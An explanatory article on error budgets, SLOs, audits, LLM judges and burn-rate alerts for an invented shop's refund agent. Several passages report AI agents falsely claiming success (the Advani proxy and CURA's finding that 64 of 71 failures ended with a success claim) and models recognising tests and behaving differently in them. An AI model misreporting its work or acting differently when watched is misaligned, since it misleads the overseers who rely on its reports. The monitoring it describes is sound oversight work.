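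*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends random human audits as the default when an evaluator can afford them. They work even if the automated judge is poor, because the evaluator controls which tasks people review. In a simulation of four agents, estimates corrected with one fixed pair of judge error rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points on average. Estimates that combined the judge with a random audit were off by less than 0.3 points. The data were partly synthetic, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real agents.

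Staff should also decide how many tasks to audit before they start. If they recalculate the interval after every task and stop when the agent appears to have passed or failed, they are more likely to reach the wrong conclusion by chance. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits with up to 3,000 tasks each and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every task. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits. They offer a method that allows constant checking, but its intervals are wider.

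### When an audit finds no failures

An audit of 400 tasks may find no examples of a rare failure, such as a payment to the wrong customer. That doesn't mean the rate is zero. If each task fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tasks without a failure

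If 400 tasks contain no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.75%, which could still mean almost 270 failures in 30 days. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the shop needs 30,000 tasks with no failures, which is 25 days of its entire traffic and 2,500 hours of staff time. Showing that the agent causes a disaster less than once in 100,000 tasks would take 300,000 tasks without one, or more than eight months of traffic.

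The rule applies to judges as well as agents. Mohammadi's better judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but its false-flag rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which is slightly above 3% because Mohammadi used a stricter limit. At that rate, if 5% of real tasks contained a fault, nearly half of the judge's flags could be wrong. Mohammadi concludes that 100 correct runs are too few to approve a judge for live use.

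The rule also assumes that the audit would have caught any failure. If reviewers notice only 80% of wrong payments, the shop needs 37,500 clean tasks to support the same claim. A judge can't easily replace the reviewers. One that wrongly flags 3% of good tasks would raise about 900 false alarms in 30,000 tasks, and someone would have to investigate each one. For its most serious failures, the shop will learn more from looking for hazards and counting blocked attempts than from waiting for an audit to find a case.

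### A fast signal and a slower figure

Audits are too slow for alerts, so the shop can use the judge's flagged rate to spot sudden changes. This rate is a proxy, a quick measurement that tends to move with the real failure rate. The shop uses it only for alerts because judges are too inaccurate for decisions about the budget. Staff also audit about 100 random tasks each week, and the shop bases budget decisions on the last four weeks of audits combined.

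A judge that misestimates the failure rate can still be good at detecting changes in it. When 4% of the agent's tasks fail, the judge raises about 73 flags a day. If a bad release doubles the failure rate to 8%, the count rises to about 110, which is noticeable within a day. An audit of 100 tasks a week would find about eight failures instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

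The proxy can be a simpler program than a language model. Advani trained one to recognise word patterns in runs where the agent had falsely claimed success. When each method could send the most suspicious 10% of runs for review, the program caught 72% of the false claims and the best language model judge caught 13%. The program took about a millisecond per run and the judge about four seconds. Advani recommends the program only for choosing which runs people should review, since half of its flags were false alarms. It also worked less well when moved between airline and retail tasks, until it had 50 to 100 new examples of each kind of outcome.

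tianpan.co's *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth*, a blog post, proposes a similar arrangement, with proxies such as how often customers rephrase a request or leave without finishing. The post gives no data on how well it works, but its account of what to do when the two measurements disagree is useful. Applied to the shop, it looks like this:

| Proxy | Audited figure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
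| Normal | Within budget | The agent is working as intended |
| Raised | Within budget | Customers are asking for different things, or the judge has changed |
| Normal | Over budget | The proxy is missing failures |
| Raised | Over budget | The agent has got worse |
| Normal | Not ready yet | Unknown |

tianpan.co considers a normal proxy with an audited figure over budget the most dangerous combination, because nothing alerts the team while failures build up. The last row matters too. A dashboard that shows green before staff have finished grading gives managers confidence they don't yet have a reason for.

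A change in the judge can look like a change in the agent. If the provider updates the model behind the judge and the judge's false-flag rate rises from 3% to 5%, flags would rise from 73 to 96 a day, just as they would if the agent's failure rate had risen to 6.5%. The shop can check for this by having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of tasks that people have already graded. Li points out that a fixed set can't reveal new mistakes that the judge makes on a new version of the agent. To find those, the shop needs to compare the judge's verdicts with the latest audits, which requires no extra grading.

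Measuring the judge well this way will take time, because four weeks of audits might contain only 16 failures. If the judge caught 13 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 57% to 93%. Specificity is easier to estimate because the same audits contain almost 400 good tasks.

### Test tasks with known answers

When a service has little traffic, reliability engineers often send it test requests so they don't have to wait for real users to run into a fault. The refund agent might receive only six requests an hour at night. If the shop sent it a test request every minute, using a copy of the payment system so that no money moved, the shop would notice a broken tool almost at once. Test requests can also cover rare and dangerous situations, such as a thief using a stolen account, and the shop can run them before a release reaches customers.

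They are much less useful for estimating how often the agent fails in normal work, because they may not resemble real requests. Even carefully designed faults may not be typical, and Mohammadi acknowledges that the faults in the simulated support desk occur in a different mix from those an agent makes on its own. Recent models also sometimes recognise tests and may behave differently in them than with real customers.

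Repeating the same tests doesn't make up for having too few of them. If the agent passes 100 test tasks 300 times each, the shop has 30,000 clean runs, but it can't use the rule of three to claim a failure rate below 0.01%. It has shown only that the agent reliably handles those 100 tasks. A consistent failure, such as rejecting every gift card purchase, would never appear if none of the tasks involved a gift card.

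Similar tests cause a milder form of this problem. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on 400 coding tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. When they treated every task as independent, they wrongly declared some agents better than others in 18.8% of the simulations. Accounting for the grouping of tasks by project reduced this to 3.5%.

The shop can make its tests more realistic by adding cases from the audits, with customers' personal details removed. But if it adds mostly failures, the tests will be harder than ordinary work, and the pass rate will be too low to use as an estimate of correctness.

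The shop should keep test results out of the correctness budget. One test a minute adds 43,200 tasks in 30 days. If the agent passed them all but got 1,440 of the 36,000 real requests wrong, its combined failure rate would be 1.8%, within the 3% budget, but customers would have received just as many wrong decisions as they would without the tests.

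## Setting the target and watching how fast the budget is spent

The invented shop requires its refund agent to be correct 97% of the time, but nothing so far justifies that number. The target determines how many customers may get a wrong decision and which alerts can warn the shop of a sudden fault.

### Choosing the number

The easiest way to set a target is to start from the agent's own record. In the mobile game example, 97.123% of requests succeeded over four weeks, and Google rounded this down to a target of 97%. The refund agent gets about 96% of its tasks right, so the same method would suggest 96%, or 95% to allow for uncertainty in the shop's audits. Google treats such a target as provisional, because a team whose service happens to run very well can commit itself to a stricter target than anyone needs. If an agent runs badly, a target based on its record would instead make its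 usual mistakes acceptable.

When users need more reliability than a service can yet deliver, Google suggests an "aspirational" SLO, which the team tracks alongside the current one without having to act when the service misses it. The shop could enforce 95% for now and track 97%. It should also set a date to start enforcing 97%, or the stricter target will have no effect.

The shop also needs to know how often its staff were wrong before the agent took over. Reviewers can mix a random sample of old staff decisions with the agent's and grade them all by the same definition of a failure, without knowing who made which. If staff got 4% wrong, a 97% target requires the agent to do better than they did. If they got 1% wrong, the target allows three times their error rate, and the shop needs a reason for that. The same comparison works if the agent replaced a rule-based program.

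Cost may supply the reason. In Google's calculation, an extra nine of availability was worth $900 in revenue. The shop can count the cost of repairs instead:

value of a stricter target = failures avoided × cost of putting one right

Moving from 97% to 99% would reduce the allowance from 1,080 wrong outcomes to 360. If each of the 720 avoided failures costs £20 to put right, the stricter target is worth £14,400 a month, or 40p per request. A better model that met it would be worth using at an extra 10p per request, but not at an extra 60p. If staff used to be right 99% of the time, using the agent at 97% would mean 720 more mistakes. But at five minutes each, 36,000 decisions would take staff 3,000 hours and cost £45,000 at £15 an hour, so the shop would still save money overall by using the agent.

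The weak point in this calculation is the £20, which covers only what the shop pays. If the agent rejects a valid £80 claim and the customer never complains, the customer loses £80 and the shop spends nothing on repairs. The calculation therefore gives a looser target when more failures go unreported. A shop that uses it should include customers' losses as well as its own.

Customers' tolerance is harder to measure. Google tries to set the target so that almost all users are happy above it and start complaining or leaving below it. To check a target, it compares each day's support tickets with the share of the budget lost that day. In its example the two tend to rise together, but one day had 40 tickets and no measured loss, which suggests the indicator missed a problem. If a service misses its target and customers are still satisfied, Google recommends loosening the target.

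That last piece of advice is unsafe for the refund agent, because customers may be satisfied with wrong decisions. The shop could learn more from customers whose cases reviewers later corrected, by checking how many buy from it again.

### Three or four nines would be too many

The formula for an error budget is easy to apply to agents. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), for example, extends it from availability to the quality of an agent's decisions. But the usual targets are too strict. A 99.9% correctness target would allow the shop 36 wrong outcomes in 30 days, and an agent that handles 50 tasks an hour and gets 4% of them wrong would use those up in 18 hours. A 99.99% target would last less than two hours. With either target, the shop would be over budget almost all the time, so the budget wouldn't help it decide when to release a change.

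The shop couldn't verify such a target either. By the rule of three, staff would have to audit 3,000 tasks and find no failures to show that the agent had reached 99.9%, and the audit would take 250 hours.

*AI Agent Reliability Engineering in 2026*, a developer's blog post, recommends three separate targets: about 99.5% for responding without an error, 99.9% for producing output in the required format, and a figure that depends on the product, rarely below 95%, for completing the task. These targets come from one person's experience, and the post gives no data. Still, it makes sense for format to have the strictest target, because a program can check the format and ask the model to try again before the customer sees anything, which it can't do for a mistaken belief about a torn lining.

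The post also recommends measuring a new baseline and resetting the task budget after any meaningful change to the model, prompt or tools. A new measurement is necessary because old audits describe an agent that the shop no longer runs. Resetting the budget is harder to defend, because customers still received the earlier wrong decisions, and a team that had overspent its budget could get a fresh one by editing a prompt.

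### Dividing the target among steps

Engineers who look after one part of an agent may want a target for that part. If all the steps in a task have to succeed and their failures are independent, each step needs a success rate of:

step target = task target^(1 ÷ number of steps)

| Steps in a task | Success rate each step needs for 97% overall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 99.7% |
| 50 | 99.94% |
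| 100 | 99.97% |

A task with ten steps that each succeed 99.7% of the time succeeds about 97% of the time (0.997¹⁰). The refund agent averages five steps, so each must succeed 99.4% of the time to reach 97%, slightly more than the current 99.2%. An agent that spends an afternoon on one job might take 100 steps, and each would have to succeed about 99.97% of the time unless the agent could notice and correct its own mistakes.

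In this calculation, assuming that steps fail independently gives nearly the highest possible task failure rate. If ten steps each fail 0.3% of the time, at most 3% of tasks can contain a failure. The rate is lower when failures tend to occur in the same tasks, and it would be only 0.3% if all ten steps always failed together.

The greater danger is that teams may measure each step using only correct inputs. Engineers might test the payment step with correct order details and find that it works 99.9% of the time. In a real task, an earlier step may have looked up the wrong order, and the payment step will then pay the wrong amount. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small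 fraction of the errors they received.

The shop should therefore divide the budget unequally. Ordinary code can check the order lookup, so the shop could allow 100 wrong outcomes for that step, 800 for judging the claim and 180 for everything else. It should count each wrong task against the step where the trouble began. Google also advises making a component at least as reliable as any important user action that can't succeed without it. If the component can't reach that level, engineers should replace it or add defences around it.

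### Groups that need their own targets

Suppose 1,800 of the shop's 36,000 requests are in Polish, and the agent gets 20% of those wrong and 2% of the other 34,200.

| Language | Requests | Wrong outcomes | Failure rate | Share of the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 1,800 | 360 | 20% | 33% |
| All others | 34,200 | 684 | 2% | 63% |
| Total | 36,000 | 1,044 | 2.9% | 97% |

The agent meets its 97% target even though it gives one in five Polish speakers a wrong decision. Those errors use up a third of the whole budget, but nobody looking only at the total would see them. If Polish speakers had their own 97% target, their budget would be 54 wrong outcomes, and the agent would have spent 667% of it.

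Google recommends labelling requests by group and setting a target for each group, such as 99.99% availability for premium customers and 99.9% for free ones. For an agent, the most useful groups are those it may handle differently, such as requests in different languages, with different payment methods or for unusual products. If the agent consistently fails in only one group, the failure is easy to miss in the overall figure.

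Suppliers' figures can hide how individual groups are doing in the same way. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (October 2026) reported trouble with one model and noted that the company's availability metrics combine all customer tiers, models and error types. The shop can't tell from a combined figure how well the one model it rents has been working.

Dividing customers too finely can also leave each group with too few requests for a useful error budget. Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, recommends at least 80 events per period for a 95% target and at least 400 for a 99% target, so that one failure uses no more than a quarter of the budget. The same rule gives about 133 for a 97% target. Each group has to meet the minimum separately. If the shop divided customers by ten languages, 20 types of product and three payment methods, it would have 600 groups with an average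 of 60 requests each. For groups with fewer than 100 events, Coralogix usually recommends direct alerts for specific failures instead of an SLO.

The problem is even worse for audits. A random sample of 400 tasks would include about 20 in Polish, with perhaps four failures. The 95% confidence interval for the Polish failure rate would then be about 6% to 44%, enough to show that something was wrong but not how bad it was. The shop should audit extra Polish requests and give them less weight when it calculates the total.

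### Burn rate and Google's alerts

A monthly total shows that something went wrong only after it has happened. Burn rate measures how quickly the budget is disappearing:

burn rate = current failure rate ÷ (1 − SLO)

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out at the end of the period. The refund agent's 4% failure rate gives a burn rate of 1.33, so its 30-day budget lasts 22.5 days. At a burn rate of 10, it would last three days.

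An alert that fires whenever the recent failure rate exceeds what the target allows can go off too often. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* calculates that, with a ten-minute window and a 99.9% target, it could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its target. With a 36-hour window, the alert avoids most of these alarms but keeps firing for 36 hours after a complete outage ends. If the alert requires the failure rate to stay high for an hour, a service could fail completely for five minutes out of every ten without setting it off, although each five-minute outage would use almost 12% of a month's budget.

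Google instead begins with the share of the budget that someone should hear about and works back to a burn rate:

burn rate threshold = share of budget × length of period ÷ length of window

Thirty days have 720 hours, so losing 2% of the budget in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4, and losing 5% in six hours is a burn rate of 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 = 6. Either should page an engineer immediately. Slower losses can go in a ticket for the next working day.

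These thresholds depend on the length of the period. For a 28-day period, the first falls to 13.44 and the second to 5.6. *How to alert on SLOs* gives 6.72 for the second, but its formula produces 5.6. A team that copies thresholds without recalculating them could easily end up with the wrong ones.

A team needs several alert thresholds because each one misses some problems. If the only alert fired at a burn rate of 36, a steady rate of 35 would use up a month's budget in under 21 hours without triggering it.

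Each alert also has two windows. The long one shows that the service has used enough of its budget to matter, and the short one, a twelfth as long, shows that the service is still using it up. The alert fires only while the error rate in both windows is above the threshold. In Google's example, a service with a 99.9% target returns errors for 15% of requests for ten minutes. The error rate crosses the threshold at once in the five-minute window and about five minutes later in the one-hour window, which sets off the alert. The alert stops five minutes after the errors do, whereas with the long window alone it would have continued for an hour.

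### The same alerts at 50 tasks an hour

Applied to the refund agent, Google's recommended settings look like this, with the numbers of failures rounded up:

| Long and short windows | Burn rate | Share of budget | Response | Server errors at the threshold | Wrong outcomes at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page | 1 | 22 of 50 |
| 6 hours, 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page | 2 | 54 of 300 |
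| 24 hours, 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Ticket | 4 | 108 of 1,200 |
| 3 days, 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Ticket | 4 | 108 of 3,600 |

The availability alert is far too sensitive. One server error among 50 requests is a 2% error rate, which gives a burn rate of 20 and pages someone. The correctness alert is not sensitive enough. It fires only if the agent gets at least 22 of 50 tasks wrong in an hour, which is 11 times its usual number of mistakes.

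The cause is the lower target. Since no more than 100% of tasks can fail, a burn rate has a ceiling, which New Relic's *Alerting on service levels* gives as:

maximum burn rate = 1 ÷ (1 − SLO)

| SLO | Maximum burn rate | Failure rate needed to reach 14.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1.44% |
| 99% | 100 | 14.4% |
| 97% | 33 | 43.2% |
| 95% | 20 | 72% |
| 90% | 10 | Impossible (144%) |

With a 90% target, an agent could get every decision wrong for an hour and use only 1.4% of its monthly budget, so the one-hour alert could never fire. Stark's *Error Budget Is All You Need* calculates that the 14.4 threshold is unreachable for any target below about 93.06%. Google acknowledges the problem and recommends changing the settings for services with such low targets. These targets are unusual for websites, but an agent doing difficult work may well have one of 90%.

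The five-minute window barely works for the refund agent at any target, because it contains about four tasks. The failure rate exceeds 43.2% only if at least two of the four fail. If a serious fault made the agent get half its decisions wrong, fewer than two of any four tasks would fail almost a third of the time, so the alert would keep switching on and off while the fault continued.

Traffic also changes over the day. At night, with six requests an hour, three mistakes would exceed the one-hour threshold while using less than 0.3% of the budget. In a busy hour with 120 requests, the agent could make 51 mistakes and use almost 5% of the budget without exceeding the threshold.

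Stark's answer is to count failures directly and alert when an hour's count reaches 2% of the monthly budget, which is 22 wrong outcomes for the shop. This is a clear improvement for services with uneven traffic, because three mistakes at night would no longer wake anyone. Stark also says this method makes the lower limit on targets irrelevant, but for the shop that is true only in busy hours. With a 90% target, 2% of the budget is 72 failures, and an ordinary hour has only 50 tasks, so the alert could not fire even if every task failed.

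The slowest alert would never stop, because the agent makes about 144 mistakes every three days and the threshold is 108. The agent really is on course to miss its target, but staff would soon ignore an alert that is always on. Enforcing a target the agent can already meet keeps the alert useful.

### When grades arrive a day late

All these alerts work only if the shop knows which tasks have failed. Suppose a fault raises the agent's failure rate from 4% to 20%, so it makes ten mistakes an hour, and reliable grades take a day to arrive. By the time they arrive, the agent has made 240 mistakes and spent 22% of the monthly budget.

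With immediate grades, the six-hour alert would have fired after a little over five hours, when the fault had used about 5% of the budget. With a day's delay, it fires after about 29 hours, when the fault has used 27%. The one-hour alert doesn't fire, since the 20% failure rate is far below its 43.2% threshold. If the shop relied on weekly audits, the budget could run out before anyone looked, since the agent would use it up in four and a half days.

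Late grades also undermine the short window, which is meant to show whether the agent is still failing. With a day's delay, it shows whether the agent was failing yesterday. The alert therefore continues for a day after engineers fix the fault, and they can't tell from it whether the fix worked.

Partial grades can be worse than none because they can make the failure rate look too low. Suppose a program immediately grades the 80% of tasks that are easy to check and finds 1% of them wrong. The other 20% need a person to grade them, and 16% of those are wrong. The true failure rate is 4%, but each day's figure is 1% until the slower grades arrive. The shop should calculate recent rates only from tasks old enough to have all their grades.

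The judge's flags arrive much sooner, and a jump to a 20% failure rate would raise the number of flags in six hours from about 18 to 55. Detecting some providers' changes may require other signals. Bajaj estimates that teams take from 24 hours to several weeks to detect an unannounced change to a supplier's model, because it doesn't raise the rate of technical errors. Recommended signals include changes in the typical length of responses and in their similarity to earlier ones. Both are easy to measure, though an agent can write longer messages without making worse decisions.

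Engineers can also detect likely failures before a task ends. *CURA* (2026) describes alarms for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one setting, the alarms caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, with a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. When the alarms brought in a stronger model, it rescued 23 of 70 tasks that would have failed. The agents' own reports did not help reveal failures, since 64 of 71 failures ended with a claim of success and none with an admission of failure.

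Early alarms are most useful for long tasks, where there is time to step in, but the refund agent takes only five steps on average. If the same rates applied to it, the alarms would catch about 610 of its 1,440 mistakes and interrupt almost 2,300 tasks that were going well. That might be worthwhile just before a payment is sent, but the alarms would be a poor basis for paging an engineer.

### Failures that arrive together

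AI agents use up their error budgets in spikes because their wrong answers come in clusters. Every task uses the same model, prompt and sources of information, so a change to any of them can affect thousands of decisions. *AI Agent Reliability Engineering in 2026* explains this correctly, but it is unfair to reliability engineers when it argues that ordinary error budgets assume independent failures spread evenly over time. Those budgets have always had to cover outages in which everything fails at once.

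Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes three such changes to its coding agent:

| Change | Began | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
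| A prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic's API was unaffected. The three changes reached different users at different times, so they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. The company began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation. Neither staff use nor internal tests initially reproduced the problems. The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. When engineers later removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

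If the success rate of a refund agent that was exactly on target fell by three percentage points, its failure rate would double from 3% to 6%. The burn rate would be 2, and the budget would be gone in 15 days. That is too slow to trigger either of Google's paging alerts or the 24-hour ticket, so only the three-day ticket would warn the shop.

Shared causes also make a comfortable margin less safe than it looks. If the shop improved its agent until only 2.5% of its decisions were wrong, it would expect about 900 failures in 30 days. If those failures were independent, the total would rarely go above 960. The expected 900 leaves 180 to spare before the total reaches 1,080, but a fault that raised the failure rate to 20% would add that many extra failures in about 21 hours, before the first late grades arrived. The shop should therefore measure its baseline over a period long enough to include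 a bad release or two.

Adding a second model may give limited protection because it may share the first one's mistakes. Google warns against a similar assumption that data centres fail independently. Two sites with 99.9% availability would together give 99.9999% if their failures were independent, but they almost always share something that can bring both down. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors were correlated on forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. Ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

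The formula for two models that are each wrong at the same rate is:

chance both are wrong = rate² + correlation × rate × (1 − rate)

If the refund agent's errors were independent, running it twice on each request would leave only about 58 shared mistakes. With a correlation of 0.68, it would leave about 1,000. Using a different model for the second run, with a correlation of 0.40, would reduce this to about 600, which is still over half the budget. Errors may be correlated differently in refund decisions than in forecasts, so the shop should measure its own correlation before relying on a second run.

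Choosing a model from another supplier doesn't guarantee less correlation either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Using a different model can still help, but this result suggests that the benefit may shrink as models improve.

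### Remedies for low traffic

Google suggests artificial traffic, among other remedies, for services with too few requests to support its alerts. If the shop sent its agent one test claim a minute, it would know within the hour if the agent dropped from its usual 59 passes in 60 to only 45. The tests need their own alert, because their successes could hide failures on real claims if the two were counted together.

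Artificial traffic is particularly good at detecting changes to a shared model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap version that requests a single token and checks whether the probabilities behind it have shifted. This works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. The researchers tested 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. Almost all involved models with downloadable weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about the changes, two providers declined to give details, and one of those added that it made changes regularly. A shift in probabilities is a good reason to run 60 test claims straight away, though it doesn't mean that refund decisions have become worse.

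Another of Google's remedies is to combine small services for monitoring, preferably ones that share a point of failure. If the shop had three agents using the same model, each with 50 tasks an hour, a combined alert would cover 150 tasks an hour, so the shop could confirm a fault in the model sooner. A fault in only one agent would take longer to detect. If a bad prompt made the refund agent fail on half its tasks while the others still failed on 4%, the combined failure rate would be about 19%, well below the one-hour threshold. The shop should combine agents for alerts about the model and keep separate figures for everything else.

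Google also suggests changing the service so that a single failure does less harm. For server errors, an automatic retry would keep one stray error from paging anyone. Retries don't help with wrong decisions, because no error message prompts the customer's device or the payment system to try again. The 24-hour hold on payments is more useful, if decisions are graded before the money is sent. The shop could limit the hold to larger refunds so that most customers don't have to wait.

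Lowering the target is the easiest remedy and the worst one here. It would make the availability alert less sensitive, but the correctness alert already takes too many failures to trigger. Reducing the correctness target from 97% to 90% would disable the one-hour alert and permit 3,600 wrong outcomes instead of 1,080. Google points out that changing a target is a product decision, and the shop shouldn't make it to suit its monitoring.

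Longer windows suit the agent better. The 24-hour alert fires when more than 108 of 1,200 tasks fail, compared with about 48 on a normal day, so chance alone would almost never set it off. If a fault raised the failure rate to 10%, this alert would catch it after about 20 hours, while the one-hour and six-hour alerts would miss it. The shop could have the 24-hour alert page someone and drop the one-hour alert.

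The shop could instead give up fixed windows. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends change-point detection, which looks for the moment when the pattern in a stream of results changes. In a common version called CUSUM, the shop would keep a running score. To detect a jump in failures from 4% to 20%, it would add 1.61 points for each failure and subtract 0.18 for each success, without letting the score fall below zero. An alarm set at 10 points would detect the jump after about 60 tasks on average, or a little over an hour, and give fewer than two false alarms a month.

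That is several times faster than the six-hour alert, but it depends on immediate and accurate grades for every task. If the shop used a judge's flags instead, it would have to recalculate the points from how often the judge flags tasks before and after the jump. The shop also has to decide in advance how large a fault to look for, because a score designed for a jump to 20% would be very slow to detect a rise to 10%. An alarm wouldn't identify the cause, which could be the model, the tools, the stored documents, the refund policy or a change in what customers ask for.

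## Deciding what happens when the budget is spent

Alerts on the refund agent's burn rate are useful only if someone acts on them. When a budget runs out, developers often have a release waiting that managers have already promised, which makes it a bad time to decide on consequences. Reliability engineers therefore write an error budget policy in advance that sets out what will happen and who must do it.

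### What a written policy contains

Google advises teams to record who wrote, reviewed and approved the policy, when they approved it and when they will look at it again. The policy should also describe the service, list the actions that follow an overspend and name who settles disagreements. Asking product managers, developers and SREs to approve the policy is a good test of the target. If developers can't accept the extra reliability work, or the product manager thinks many users would suffer before anyone had to act, the three groups should change the target before approving the policy.

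Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, wrote one for Google's imaginary mobile game. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* sets out the rules that the software company applies to its own teams. The invented shop could borrow from both:

| | Google's example | GitLab's policy | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named author and approver | Product managers for spending, infrastructure managers for the target | Head of customer service |
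| Trigger | Budget for the past four weeks is gone | More than 20 minutes of failure in 28 days (99.95%) | Four weeks of audits show more than 3% wrong outcomes |
| Action | Halt changes and releases | Reliability comes before features, with possible restrictions after three months | Freeze changes and limit what the agent does alone |
| Exceptions | Top-priority bugs and security fixes | Planned repairs or an urgent business goal, for a limited time | Changes that reduce wrong decisions in tests |
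| Appeal | The chief technology officer decides | A product director and a senior infrastructure manager approve exceptions | The managing director decides |
| Review | After about a year | Monthly, with a date for each exception | Every three months and after a change of model |

Thurgood's policy also requires action when only part of the budget is spent. If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem that includes at least one top-priority repair. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must include the repair in the next quarter's plan. This rule would help the refund agent's Polish-speaking customers, whose wrong outcomes used a third of the budget. The shop would have to fix the problem even though the agent as a whole met its target.

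The shop's trigger is harder to apply than Google's because it depends on a sample. An agent that is wrong exactly 3% of the time would exceed 3% in about four out of ten audits of 400 tasks. The shop could wait until the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 3%, but then it would act on an agent that is wrong 4% of the time in only about a quarter of audits. The shop has to state in its policy which mistake it would rather make. Acting on the plain estimate makes sense if the response is mild and easy to reverse, but a long freeze needs stronger evidence.

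### Errors that continue through a freeze

A release freeze helps a web service because changes cause most outages. But the refund agent makes about 48 wrong decisions a day, or 1,440 a month, whether or not anyone releases anything, so a freeze that lasts until the agent is back on target will never end.

Web services occasionally have the same trouble. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, describe an invented service with a 99.9% target that starts returning errors for 0.15% of requests, and nobody can find the cause. After 20 days the 30-day budget is gone and the SREs stop ordinary releases, which frees people to look for the cause, but the errors continue. Developers release weekly patches that make the service faster but no more reliable. After 60 days the 90-day budget is also gone, and the SREs ask senior managers for more developers, who eventually find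 design faults and reduce the errors by rebuilding some features.

For the refund agent, the equivalent of rebuilding may be switching to a new model, which a strict freeze would forbid. Thurgood exempts only fixes for top-priority bugs and security problems, and a better model isn't clearly one of these. The shop needs an exception for changes that reduce wrong decisions. Developers could claim that almost any new model does this, so they should have to show it before the exception applies.

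One way to compare a new model with the current one is to replay old requests through both, using a copy of the payment system. Suppose the current model gets 80 of 2,000 requests wrong and the new one 40, with 24 mistakes in common. If each decision is a yes or a no, the models disagree on 72 requests, which staff can grade in six hours. The new model would be right in 56 of those, far more than chance would explain. A replay can't show how a customer would have answered a question that only the new model asks, so the shop should then try the model on a small share of live requests.

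Even a successful fix takes time to restore the budget. If the new model halves the failure rate to 2%, the 30-day total of wrong outcomes falls by 24 a day and takes 15 days to drop from 1,440 to the permitted 1,080. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, suggest waiting to lift a freeze until the team has also recovered about 20% of its budget, so that a minor fault doesn't start another one. That would take the shop 24 days in total.

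A freeze also doesn't bind the model's supplier, which can change the model or the systems around it even when the shop has released nothing. Thurgood lets a team carry on with features if another team's service caused the overspend and that team has frozen its own releases, but a model supplier is unlikely to freeze anything for one shop. Hilton and colleagues advise teams in this position to find out how reliable the platform has been and, if it won't improve, to build a way around it. The shop could keep a second supplier's model ready and test it regularly, though it would have to audit that model too.

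### What a freeze still prevents

A freeze is still useful for agents despite these limits. It stops the team from introducing new faults through changes to a prompt, tool or model, which would put the agent even further over its error budget. Anthropic itself made all three changes that worsened its coding agent in spring 2026, and one was a single instruction in a prompt.

But a freeze leaves the last bad change in place. If a new prompt raises the refund agent's failure rate from 2.5% to 6%, it causes 42 extra wrong decisions a day until someone removes it. The policy should therefore require engineers to consider undoing recent changes before they freeze anything. They need to do this early. In Tipton and Bramley's example, two weeks of daily releases had followed the fault by the time the first repair failed, and undoing them was no longer practical.

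Freezing also makes the cause easier to find. If the failure rate jumps while the shop's prompts and tools stay the same, engineers can concentrate on the supplier, the stored documents and customers' requests.

Google's engineers disagree about when to freeze releases. Thurgood halts changes whenever the budget is spent. Tipton and Bramley describe a policy that lets releases continue if engineers find the cause of an outage, undo it and think it unlikely to recur. In their example, a 50% outage lasting an hour uses about 70% of a 30-day budget, and ordinary background errors use the rest. The policy freezes releases only for faults nobody can explain. Hilton and colleagues call a freeze a last resort, partly because developers may keep writing features that they can't release. Google expects an unusual number of failures in the week after a holiday freeze, when all the delayed changes reach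 users.

Hilton and colleagues suggest milder responses. A team that normally spends 5% of its time on reliability could agree to raise that to 50% while the service is over budget. It could also put one person in charge of analysing the failures, with managers promising to act on the recommendations. Both would suit the refund agent. They also suggest running more copies of the service, but this wouldn't suit the agent because the extra copies would make the same wrong decisions.

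### Letting the budget set the agent's autonomy

An agent offers a lever that a web server doesn't, because a company can change how much it does without asking anyone. Telukunta and colleagues build this into their CASE framework, a scheme from August 2026 for governing AI agents in large companies. Their budget is the usual one, counted in decisions. Invented actions, breaches of policy, actions outside the agent's remit and cost overruns all use it up, along with ordinary failures. The agent's autonomy then depends on what remains:

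autonomy at time t = g(budget remaining at time t)

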